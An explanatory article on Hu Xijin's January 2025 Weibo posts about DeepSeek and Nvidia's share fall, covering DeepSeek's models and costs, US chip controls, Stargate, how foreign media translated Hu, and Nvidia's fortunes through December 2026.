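# Hu Xijin on DeepSeek and the Nvidia share fall of January 2025

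## Hu Xijin, DeepSeek and the events of January 2025

Hu Xijin is a Chinese journalist and political commentator who edited *Global Times*, a state-owned tabloid, from 2005 until December 2021. In late January 2025 he wrote several posts about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had released two cheap and capable language models within a month. He published much of this commentary on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. On Monday 27 January investors sold off shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the US market for AI data-centre chips, and it lost about $589 billion in market value. Hu presented the episode as a blow to America's high-spending approach to technology and as a sign that US restrictions on chip sales to China may backfire. Readers outside China know these posts mostly through translated excerpts in the foreign press.

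### A party newspaperman with a mass following

*Global Times* belongs to *People's Daily*, the flagship newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, and Hu made it outspoken. When he announced his retirement in December 2021, the Taipei Times described him as a leading voice of strident nationalism and recalled some of his better-known insults, such as comparing Australia to chewing gum on the sole of China's shoe. He stayed on as a special commentator for the paper and promised to keep doing all he could for the party's "news and public opinion work". He had 24 million Weibo followers then. By late 2024 he had over 24.8 million, according to Koetse's *Hu Xijin’s Comeback to Weibo*.

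Foreign reporters quote Hu partly because they suspect that he knows what officials think. He has encouraged the idea without quite confirming it. In a 2019 interview with Bloomberg News, quoted in ThePrint's *Global Times ex-editor, ‘banned’ from social media in July*, he spoke of a "tacit understanding" with officials and was unsure whether they passed him information on purpose. The China Media Project, a research organisation in Hong Kong, says observers have treated him as a bellwether for where the leadership wants to steer public opinion. His detractors on Weibo call him "Frisbee Hu", after a dog that runs wherever its master throws the frisbee.

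A post by Hu may therefore reveal more about official thinking than a post by an ordinary nationalist blogger. It is hard to say how much more, and Hu misread the party line in front of millions of people in the summer of 2024.

### The silence of 2024

That July the party's leaders held the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic policy for years ahead. On 22 July Hu published a commentary on its resolution on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and blogging app. The post later disappeared, but *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (Global Voices, 2024) includes a long extract. Hu argued that the resolution had put private and public ownership on a truly equal footing and no longer distinguished which was primary or which played the leading role. He mocked people who had once advised private business to leave the field. ThePrint points out that he left out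 a key phrase from the meeting, which said that the state sector remains the mainstay of the economy.

Other commentators attacked him for it. One influencer with 7.7 million followers objected that the constitution makes public ownership the main body of the economy, and that a veteran propagandist should not alter it. The commentary disappeared, and Hu, who normally posted many times a day, posted nothing from 27 July.

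The headlines overstate how certain it is that the authorities formally banned him. ThePrint describes a reported ban of 30 days, but the influencer who attacked Hu noticed that Hu's account carried no "banned" label. Koetse found no official statement, only speculation, some of it about other sensitive topics. The timing makes the plenum commentary by far the most likely cause. Hu's column stayed on the *Global Times* homepage throughout, which the China Media Project took as a hint that his exile was always going to be short.

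Hu reappeared on 31 October, 96 days after he fell silent, with a post praising a new bridge between Beijing and neighbouring Hebei province. (ThePrint dates his return to 1 November, when he wrote about a road trip to historical and revolutionary sites.) He did not explain the gap. Some bloggers complained that the new posts had no "soul". Two of the posts, on Donald Trump's election victory, were one sentence each.

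Hu posted on Weibo about DeepSeek and Nvidia on 28 January 2025, less than three months after that return. He had apparently got into trouble for praising the private economy too warmly, and he was now writing about a private company's success. The subject was probably safer this time, because he could praise a Chinese firm that had unsettled Wall Street without having to interpret a party document.

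### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek is a research lab in Hangzhou. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. Press reports from January 2025 often confuse two of its models.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model of the kind used in chatbots, on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A design known as a mixture of experts makes it comparatively cheap to run. Parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, or "experts", and a routing mechanism picks only a few of them for each fragment of text. The model therefore uses about 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the total, at each step.

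A well-known weakness of this design is that the router can keep choosing the same experts, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another method. The company's engineers gave each expert a small bias that affects only the router's choice, then lowered it after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raised it when the expert was underused. They also did much of the arithmetic at low numerical precision and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

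DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The main phase took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. DeepSeek put the cost of the full training at under $6 million, which covers chip rental but not the earlier research. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time, but trailed both on factual questions in English.

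DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. DeepSeek's researchers built it on V3's base version, and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) they explain how. They began with an experiment, R1-Zero, in which the model learned to reason without any human-written solutions to imitate:

1. The researchers gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check.
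2. The model produced 16 attempts at each problem.
3. The program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for following the required format. It did not judge the reasoning in between.
4. The training algorithm compared each reward with the average for the group of 16, and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

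During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also got longer as it learned to check and revise its work, which improved its results. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. For R1, the researchers added thousands of readable worked examples and further rounds of training, some on writing and general questions.

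In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", an American reasoning model. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $60 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much.

The other reason for the attention was that both were open-weight models, which meant anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI sold access to o1 but did not release the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the very permissive MIT licence, so a company with enough hardware could run it on its own machines and build a product on it without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek also invited people to use R1 for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and released six smaller models made that way. In the argument that followed, outsiders could test how good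 R1 was, but they could not tell from the downloaded model what it had cost to make.

The cost figure was DeepSeek's own claim, and it was often applied to the wrong model. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) compared the figure of under $6 million with the reported cost of developing o1. But the natural counterpart of o1 is R1, and the figure is for V3.

### The chip controls

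The H800 chips made the story political. Since October 2022, US export rules have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rules are meant to limit China's compute, the computing power available for training AI models and for inference (running finished models to answer users). Nvidia responded to the first version of the rules with the H800, a less capable chip that it designed for Chinese customers and could still legally sell them. In October 2023, the US updated the rules to block H800 sales as well.

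The rules govern sales, so a Chinese company that had bought H800s before the update could go on using them. DeepSeek's use of these chips to train V3 is therefore not by itself evidence of smuggling. On the day of the share fall, an Nvidia spokesperson called DeepSeek's work an example of what developers could do with "compute that is fully export control compliant", according to Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path*. Nvidia was not a neutral source, because it had made the chips.

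### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, one day after the release of R1, President Trump announced at the White House a very large American investment in AI. A photograph in Nolan (2025), *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, shows him there with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle.

The Stargate Project was a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres and other AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The partners promised in OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) to start deploying $100 billion "immediately", with construction already under way in Texas. The initial shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. Nvidia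 was among the technology partners.

The announcement was staged at the White House but named no government money. It was a statement of intent, and most of the $500 billion was years away. But it attached a huge figure to the American approach in the same week that DeepSeek's much smaller figure began to circulate, and people compared the two.

### From the release of V3 to the share fall

| Date | Event |
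|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | Trump and the partners announce Stargate |
| 25–26 January (weekend) | DeepSeek's app passes ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| 28 January | Hu posts on Weibo about the episode |

Investors were slow to react. V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month, and R1 for a week. That week Nvidia had overtaken Apple as the world's most valuable listed company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Then DeepSeek's app climbed the download chart over the weekend, and on Monday investors sold. They worried that if good models needed far less computing power than expected, technology companies might soon buy fewer of Nvidia's expensive chips.

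Nvidia's shares had closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January, a price that Athrappully (2025), in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, gives. They closed at $118.58 on Monday. The fall was

(142.62 − 118.58) ÷ 142.62 = 24.04 ÷ 142.62 = 16.86%.

Nvidia had roughly 24.5 billion shares, so a drop of $24.04 per share comes to about $589 billion, the loss Bloomberg reported in a story carried by The Edge Singapore. Athrappully gives a closing price of $118.51 and a slightly larger loss of $593.7 billion, and many headlines rounded the loss up to $600 billion.

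Nvidia's January 2025 fall was then the largest one-day loss of value by any US company, more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. It may no longer be the record. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock crash* (2026) reports another "record wipeout" for Nvidia in November 2026, after a slide of several weeks.

Other shares fell along with Nvidia's. Broadcom, another American chipmaker, also lost 17%, or about $200 billion, and Oracle lost 14% six days after the Stargate announcement. The Nasdaq, an index heavy with technology companies, ended the day 3.1% lower. Shares in electricity companies fell too, because investors had bought them expecting data centres to need ever more power. By mid-afternoon Constellation Energy was down 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter, McKenna reported.

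Americans were already describing this as a contest between nations before Hu's post of 28 January. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the AI race would be very competitive and that the United States could not be complacent.

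## What Hu posted and how foreign media quoted it

Hu's best-known remarks about DeepSeek come from a Weibo post of 28 January 2025, the day after the sell-off and the eve of the Lunar New Year. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* carried excerpts the same day. Hu wrote that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech" and that an "explosive question mark" hung over the American way of developing technology. Bloomberg also quoted him, apparently from the same post, as calling DeepSeek "the first Chinese startup" to change a whole industry's expectations so profoundly.

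Only the three words "explosive question mark" in the second remark are certainly Hu's. Bloomberg's reporters supplied the rest of the sentence, including the description of the American model as one of "unparalleled" investment. Because Hu's criticism of American spending survives only in this paraphrase, it is unclear whether he mentioned particular companies or sums. No post in which he names Stargate has been found. The contrast between DeepSeek's $6 million and Stargate's $500 billion is an inference from the paraphrase and can't be quoted as Hu's, though it was a natural one to draw a week after the White House announcement.

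The excerpts are milder than Hu's reputation suggests. He describes a myth as shaken, not destroyed, and raises a question without answering it. His boldest claim, about the "first" startup, is debatable because ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had already pushed Meta and Google into building their own short-video feeds.

The quotations also appear in *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs*, in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News. Gulf News republished Bloomberg's text under its own, ruder headline, so the article is not independent evidence of what Hu posted.

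### A modest chatbot

Bloomberg's story ends with an answer from DeepSeek's chatbot that went viral in China. Asked why Nvidia's shares had plunged, the chatbot listed six factors, of which Bloomberg names three: interest-rate expectations, Nvidia's high valuation and competition in the industry. It concluded that the fall "has nothing to do with DeepSeek". Bloomberg credits the answer to "Weibo users including Hu" and does not say who first asked the question.

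Hu was telling his followers that DeepSeek had shaken an entire industry while showing them a chatbot's statement that it had not. He presumably found this funny, as many other people did. The chatbot's answer is worth very little as an explanation of the share fall. High valuations and interest rates are standard explanations for almost any bad day in technology shares, and a chatbot has no special knowledge of why investors sold.

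### The passage in the New York Times

Hu's fullest surviving statement about the chip controls appears in the New York Times article *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment*, by Li Yuan, published in late January. He wrote that a nation with China's technological resources "cannot truly be suppressed", and that sanctions in one area would only bring about "more comprehensive and resilient progress" in China, and perhaps breakthroughs that overtook the United States. He added that American semiconductor policy "may ultimately backfire on the U.S."

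The article gives no date or platform for this text. It may come from the 28 January post, another Weibo post or somewhere else, and it could have been written before Nvidia's shares fell.

Hu's argument here is about incentives. If Chinese companies cannot buy a component, they have a reason to make it themselves or find a method that doesn't need it, and what they learn may be useful well beyond that component. He presents the worst outcome for the United States as a possibility and sets no date for it. That makes the claim hard to refute, since controls that have not backfired yet may still do so later.

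Defense One published a blunter version in February in *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* (2025), an essay by the analysts Tye Graham and P.W. Singer. They report that Hu treated DeepSeek's success as evidence that US sanctions had "failed to block China's progress". In this version the sanctions have already failed, whereas the New York Times passage is a forecast. Graham and Singer do not say when or where Hu wrote it either. They may have found a different post, or translated the same one more freely.

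Bloomberg attributes the strongest line in its story, that American export curbs "have failed completely", to an unnamed Weibo user, not to Hu. Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) quotes a very similar sentence from Chen Xi, a military commentator writing on WeChat. Reuters does not quote Hu.

### "You copied your homework"

On 29 January Hu asked DeepSeek's chatbot a question and posted the result on Weibo. By then people in the United States were accusing the company of having used OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI was investigating. The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported the exchange on 31 January, and Asia Business Daily's *It Feels Like Being Accused of 'Copying Homework'* retold it in English.

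Hu told the chatbot that DeepSeek was suspected of stealing OpenAI's model technology and asked it to answer honestly. It replied that this was frustrating, like being accused in class of copying homework after staying up all night to solve the problems. It said that everyone who works in AI stands on the shoulders of giants. It also argued that OpenAI had never released its model and that even OpenAI's staff reportedly did not know all of the training data, "so where exactly did we steal from?"

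Hu suggested that the suspicions had political motives. The chatbot's reply agreed that they probably came from commercial competition or geopolitical conflict, and included complaints about the cost of computing and the eye strain of cleaning data.

The chatbot's answer is charming but poor evidence, because a language model does not remember its own training and readily agrees with the view a question implies. The argument about the unreleased model also misses the point, because distillation needs only a model's answers, and OpenAI was selling those to the public. Asia Business Daily made matters worse with the subheading "DeepSeek Responds to Allegations", which would lead a hurried reader to think the company had issued a statement. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was avoiding the press at the time.

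In his own comments in the same post, Hu contrasted the moods in China and the United States. The Chinese government had made no official statement about DeepSeek. Liang had attended a government round table, but nobody outside it knew what he had said, and journalists had not managed to interview him. In the United States, Trump had talked about DeepSeek and technology shares had plummeted. "This was not orchestrated by China but happened naturally," Hu wrote. He conceded that China's overall technological capability does not match that of the United States, but said the episode had shown China's "tremendous explosive power".

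That concession is the most important sentence missing from the better-known English quotations. Bloomberg's story came out a day before it, but Graham and Singer were writing in February and could have quoted it.

Asia Business Daily also reports that Hu asked the chatbot whether a series of American efforts could suppress DeepSeek. It replied that every frantic new ban only showed how afraid the Americans were. The newspaper dates this exchange only to "the day before", which probably means 28 January but could mean 30 January, the day before Yonhap's report. The chatbot's reply sounds very much like Hu and is likely to be misattributed to him.

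### The missing originals

Web searches have not found the Chinese original of any of these passages. They also found no post by Hu on X and no video of him discussing DeepSeek, but neither was searched for separately, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

Nobody can check the translations without Hu's original posts, and the words that matter most are small ones such as "may" and "shook". The homework post went through the most stages. Hu wrote it in Chinese, Yonhap reported it in South Korea, Asia Business Daily rewrote Yonhap's report, and translation software helped produce the English. Some errors are obvious. The English text misnames DeepSeek's founder as "Liang Yuanfeng" and describes Trump, who had taken office nine days before Hu's post, as a former president. The general sense of Hu's remarks is probably intact, since they are coherent and consistent with what he wrote elsewhere,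 but it would be unwise to base an argument on a single word.

### How the outlets presented him

Every outlet said that Hu had edited *Global Times*. Bloomberg called the paper "state-backed", and the New York Times called it a "Communist Party tabloid" and Hu "a retired editor in chief". Defense One added that he was nationalistic and outspoken. Asia Business Daily went furthest, describing him as a prominent "state-affiliated commentator" who was promoting DeepSeek "day after day".

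The New York Times described Hu as a retired editor, while Asia Business Daily described him as a state-affiliated commentator. Readers may take a retired editor's words as his own opinion, but suspect that a state-affiliated commentator may be passing on somebody else's. Both labels have some basis, since Hu had retired as editor of the Global Times but kept a tie to the paper.

The sources quoted alongside Hu also affect how he comes across. Bloomberg paired him with Feng Ji, co-founder of the studio that made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, who wrote that DeepSeek might "change a nation's fortune". Beside the delighted Feng, Hu seems like another proud citizen. In Defense One, he appears after an expert from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and a state newspaper, and the essay moves within two sentences from what Hu wrote to what "Beijing seeks". Graham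 and Singer offer no evidence linking the two.

Bloomberg, Defense One and Asia Business Daily all leave out Hu's silence of about three months in 2024. Bloomberg's newsroom knew about it, since its own *Ex-China Editor Hu Banned on Social Media After Post on Economy* (2024) had cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Hu's accounts were suspended. That anonymous source is better evidence of a formal ban than the speculation on Weibo, though weaker than an official statement. Readers who knew about the silence and the reported suspension would have been slower to treat Hu as a mouthpiece.

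### Whom Hu speaks for

There was an official effort to promote DeepSeek. *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* (Paul and Nellis, 2025) reported findings by Graphika, a New York firm that monitors online influence campaigns for clients. Graphika found that in the week before the share fall, accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media spread coverage of the launch and promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance. The accounts posted on X, Facebook, Instagram, Weibo and Toutiao, a Chinese news app. Graphika also found a YouTube video on a channel that behaved like part of a known influence campaign of at least 30 channels.

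This casts some doubt on Hu's remark that China had not orchestrated the uproar, but does not refute it. Graphika measured a small spike in discussion of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on X right after 20 January, and a much larger rise that began on Friday 24 January and built up over the weekend. The reported findings do not establish how much of that rise the state-linked accounts caused. American engineers and investors had reasons of their own to talk about a cheap model they could download and test, and embassies may simply have joined a conversation that favoured China.

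The findings do not tie Hu to the effort either. Graphika's *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* describes the participants as "state, state-linked, and pro-China actors", a description broad enough to include him, but neither the firm's summary nor the Reuters report names him. His dated posts all come after the share fall, too late to be part of the early push.

A commentary from DeepSeek's home province gives a better idea of what officials wanted people to think. It appeared on Zhejiang Publicity, a blog run by the provincial party committee's publicity department. According to Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025), which translates the piece in full, the blog's staff wrote it on 28 January, when most of the country was on holiday. Reuters reports that it was published on the 29th and read more than 100,000 times.

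The essay is proud of DeepSeek and wary of boasting. It complains that Chinese discussion of technology swings between claims that the country is "light-years ahead" and despair that it is "decades behind". No country leads in everything, it argues, and DeepSeek's greatest strength is that researchers anywhere can use its open model. (It also gives V3's cost as the cost of R1, the same slip that many foreign reporters made.)

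In Reuters' translation, the essay urges people to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism". Pekingnology's translation of what appears to be the same passage recommends "transcending a narrow, competitive mindset". Reuters' wording rebukes people who crow over DeepSeek's success, while Pekingnology's is closer to an appeal for international cooperation. Pekingnology's version also includes the complaint about "light-years ahead", so the warning is real, but the phrase that made it famous may owe much to Reuters' translator. Hu's phrases could have changed just as much in translation, and nobody has published a second translation to compare them with.

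Hu's position was fairly close to the essay's. He and the provincial office both admitted that China does not lead everywhere but insisted that American containment would not stop it. Some academics went much further. According to ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese*, Liu Dian of Fudan University saw the beginning of a new world order.

On the chip controls, official voices were at least as firm as Hu:

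- On 28 January *Global Times* quoted a telecommunications analyst who called DeepSeek's success a failure of the Biden administration's policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China*. The paper also called for cooperation between the two countries.
- On 3 February Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told reporters in New York that technological containment does not work and that the United States in particular should learn this lesson. The Chinese edition of *Global Times* reported the remarks.
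- Two days later an editorial, Global Times' *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation*, argued that sanctions had "catalyzed alternative pathways". This is nearly the argument that Hu makes in the New York Times passage.

The surviving excerpts of Hu's DeepSeek posts don't show that he was announcing the official line a few days early, because the position he took was not new. Reuters notes that *Global Times* had reacted in much the same way in 2023, when Huawei released an advanced phone despite American sanctions. Hu had edited that paper for 16 years and could have written the posts without guidance from officials. If he had taken an unfamiliar position that officials later adopted, that would be some evidence of guidance.

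Hu hardly needed instructions to post about DeepSeek. He had a mass following and had recently returned from a long absence, and the subject was popular. On the evening of the share fall, four of the ten most popular topics on Weibo concerned DeepSeek, according to the New York Times. Yuan writes that the news lifted a discouraged technology industry and a public living through a stagnant economy. Hu's posts are good evidence of what a prominent nationalist could safely say about DeepSeek that week, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership privately believed about American spending or the chip controls.

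## Did the Nvidia fall discredit American AI spending?

Hu's "explosive question mark" over the American way of developing technology implies an argument, though none of the surviving excerpts sets it out in full. Pieced together from the translations, it runs roughly like this:

1. A Chinese company made a model about as good as the leading American ones for a tiny fraction of the money.
2. Investors saw what this meant and marked down Nvidia, which sells the chips for the expensive approach.
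3. The American habit of spending ever more on computing is therefore in doubt.

DeepSeek did build a cheap model, although the widely quoted price covers only part of what it cost. Investors marked Nvidia down on a guess about future chip sales, and those sales grew enormously over the next two years. As of December 2026, it is still unclear whether all the American spending on AI will pay for itself, mostly for reasons that have little to do with DeepSeek.

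### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek's engineers added up the hours that chips spent on V3's training and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the total down by stage:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
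| Post-training (refining the model's answers) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. The total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as the company openly says, and also salaries and the price of buying the chips.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this point to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2025. He said DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments before the final run, so it was unfair to compare $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms were said to need. Allen also said the figure excluded post-training, which is not quite right, since the table includes 5,000 hours of it. But the table leaves out the training of a model in the R1 series from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training.

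Allen cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and High-Flyer presumably used some of the servers itself. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the servers cost nearly 30 times the headline figure.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It concludes that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and the compute it needs.

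*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times V3's total, on H100s, a better chip than the H800. Most of the gap is because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many.

Hu's starting point therefore holds up fairly well. DeepSeek had made a large gain in efficiency, perhaps tenfold over a comparable American model, but had not matched the best unreleased American work. Allen judged its January 2025 models comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer.

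The comparison with Stargate is much weaker. The ratio of $500 billion to $5.576 million, about 90,000 to one, is meaningless because the smaller sum is two months' notional rent for training one model, while the larger is meant to pay for data centres that will train many models and run them for users over many years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects in *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* that this one site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s in late 2028. That would be enough to repeat V3's whole training in about 33 minutes if the work could be divided perfectly, which it can't.

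A fairer comparison uses rental prices for both models. At the same $2 an hour, training Llama would have cost about $62 million. The nearest counterpart to Stargate's budget is the estimated $1.63 billion spent on DeepSeek's servers, though that paid for a far smaller operation.

### The distillation charge

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had distilled its models, meaning that DeepSeek had trained its own models on their answers. If so, DeepSeek got part of V3's or R1's quality for the price of those answers, while OpenAI had paid for the research behind them. But distillation is a poor explanation for the low number of chip-hours. About 96% of V3's hours went into the main training run, and training on the same amount of text takes about as many hours whether people or AI models wrote it.

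The charge weakens one part of Hu's case, because a cheap model that depends on an expensive one does not show that the expensive one was unnecessary. But if a rival can get much of the benefit of an American model for a few million dollars, whoever paid for the original may struggle to earn the money back.

The answers Hu reposted from the chatbot do not settle any of this, because training adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts text well and leaves no record of where the text came from or what the chips cost. DeepSeek had also finished training both models before 27 January, so the chatbot could at most search the web for the share fall and repeat what journalists were writing.

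### Why investors sold

Nolan (2025), *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*, also attributes the fall to fear that technology companies would order fewer of Nvidia's best chips. This explanation fits the simultaneous fall in the shares of chipmakers and power companies.

A share price reflects expectations about a company's future profits, so a 17% fall in one day shows that those expectations changed sharply, but not that they became more accurate. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since V3's cost figure had already been public for a month. Allen thought media and consumer interest had driven the fall, partly because people using free chatbots had never seen a model write out its reasoning. If so, investors were reacting to the publicity at least as much as to the engineering.

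Nvidia is also only the seller. If AI needs fewer chips, Nvidia loses sales but its customers save money, and the heads of Google and Microsoft both praised DeepSeek on their next earnings calls. Even the effect on Nvidia depends on how much more AI people use once it is cheap:

spending on chips = amount of AI work × chip cost per unit of work

If the chip cost of a task falls to a tenth and people run five times as many tasks, spending halves. If they run twenty times as many, it doubles. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

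Nvidia expected the second outcome. In a statement at the time of the fall, which Nolan quotes, it said that inference "requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs", and it pointed to "test-time scaling", in which a reasoning model gives better answers by writing out more intermediate steps, each of which takes chip time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, added in February that investors had pictured only an initial training run followed by inference, and had overlooked the computing needed to teach a model to reason. Huang had a commercial interest in arguing this, but DeepSeek's own results supported him, because R1-Zero's scores had risen as its answers grew longer.

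### Nvidia's sales and share price

Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their loss by 21 February 2025. Five days later the company reported record revenue of $130.5 billion for the year, which McKenna (2025), in *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*, took as a sign that DeepSeek had not hurt sales. But Nvidia's financial year had ended on 26 January, the day before the fall, so it was too early to tell. The same article includes a better sign: Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were planning to invest up to $320 billion in AI and data centres, and their chief executives had discussed those plans with investors after the fall.

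Nvidia's later results show more clearly that investors who feared in January 2025 that chip orders would soon shrink were wrong. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. That is nearly as much in a quarter as in the whole financial year before the DeepSeek sell-off.

The share price is another matter. On 4 December 2026 a short report in a Chinese business newspaper, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), gave a price of $136.81 during trading, down 9.14%. The shares then recovered slightly and ended the day down 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). From these figures:

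previous close = 136.81 ÷ (1 − 0.0914) = $150.57

close on 4 December = 150.57 × (1 − 0.0781) = $138.81

This price is about 3% below Nvidia's close of $142.62 on the last trading day before the DeepSeek fall. It is also only about 13 times annual earnings per share, based on the latest quarter, which is low for a company that has just doubled its revenue. Investors evidently doubt that the profits will last.

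Nvidia's share price alone does not show that Hu was right, because most of the fall was recent and had other causes. Dina (2026) reported on 21 November, in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, that Nvidia had lost $2.6 trillion in value in seven weeks. It lost about $800 billion of that in the week Huang resigned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). The US financial regulator was examining the company's accounts, which is not evidence of wrongdoing but is a reason to treat the latest revenue figures with some caution. By early December Huang was back as chief executive, and senators were asking how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China.

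One worry on 4 December was close to the question Hu had raised. OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that investors were asking whether AI could ever earn enough to justify the money going into chips and data centres. But even that day's fall is hard to attribute to that worry alone, because Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* also mentions a late financial filing by Nvidia and fears of tighter export controls. One analyst it quotes thought that demand had probably shifted rather than collapsed, since revenue at OpenAI's rival Anthropic was still growing healthily.

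### What the companies went on to build

Stargate went ahead after its White House announcement. By November 2026 construction was well under way at Stargate Frontier, a Texas campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in the *Cleanview Newsletter*, reports that the state has permitted 620 gas engines to power it. Another Stargate campus, at Abilene, led a list of active Texas data-centre projects totalling $89.5 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

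The plan is far from complete and could fail. In July 2026 ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of an American trade report, described serious risks and said the organisers still had to prove they could turn the $500 billion idea into working infrastructure. Texas' governor-elect has promised to pause data-centre permits. Oracle signed a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI in 2025, and its shares fell to their lowest in more than three years on news that OpenAI's revenue was flat.

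The build-up continued worldwide. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. Chip buyers plainly did not conclude from the events of January 2025 that they needed fewer chips. They may still be overbuilding, as railway companies did in the nineteenth century, and only their future revenue can show whether they are.

### Cheaper models, more computing

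Hu was right that clever engineering could make capable AI far cheaper. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3's training time alone suggests better algorithms could keep improving models even if advances in compute suddenly stopped. The paper attributes V3's performance partly to its mixture-of-experts design, low-precision arithmetic, and multi-head latent attention, a method that compresses some of the data a model must hold in memory while it writes an answer.

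American companies could use DeepSeek's methods too. DeepSeek published them, so a firm with more chips could apply them on a larger scale. Allen told the House committee that American firms already understood some of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements but had not disclosed them, and that others were new.

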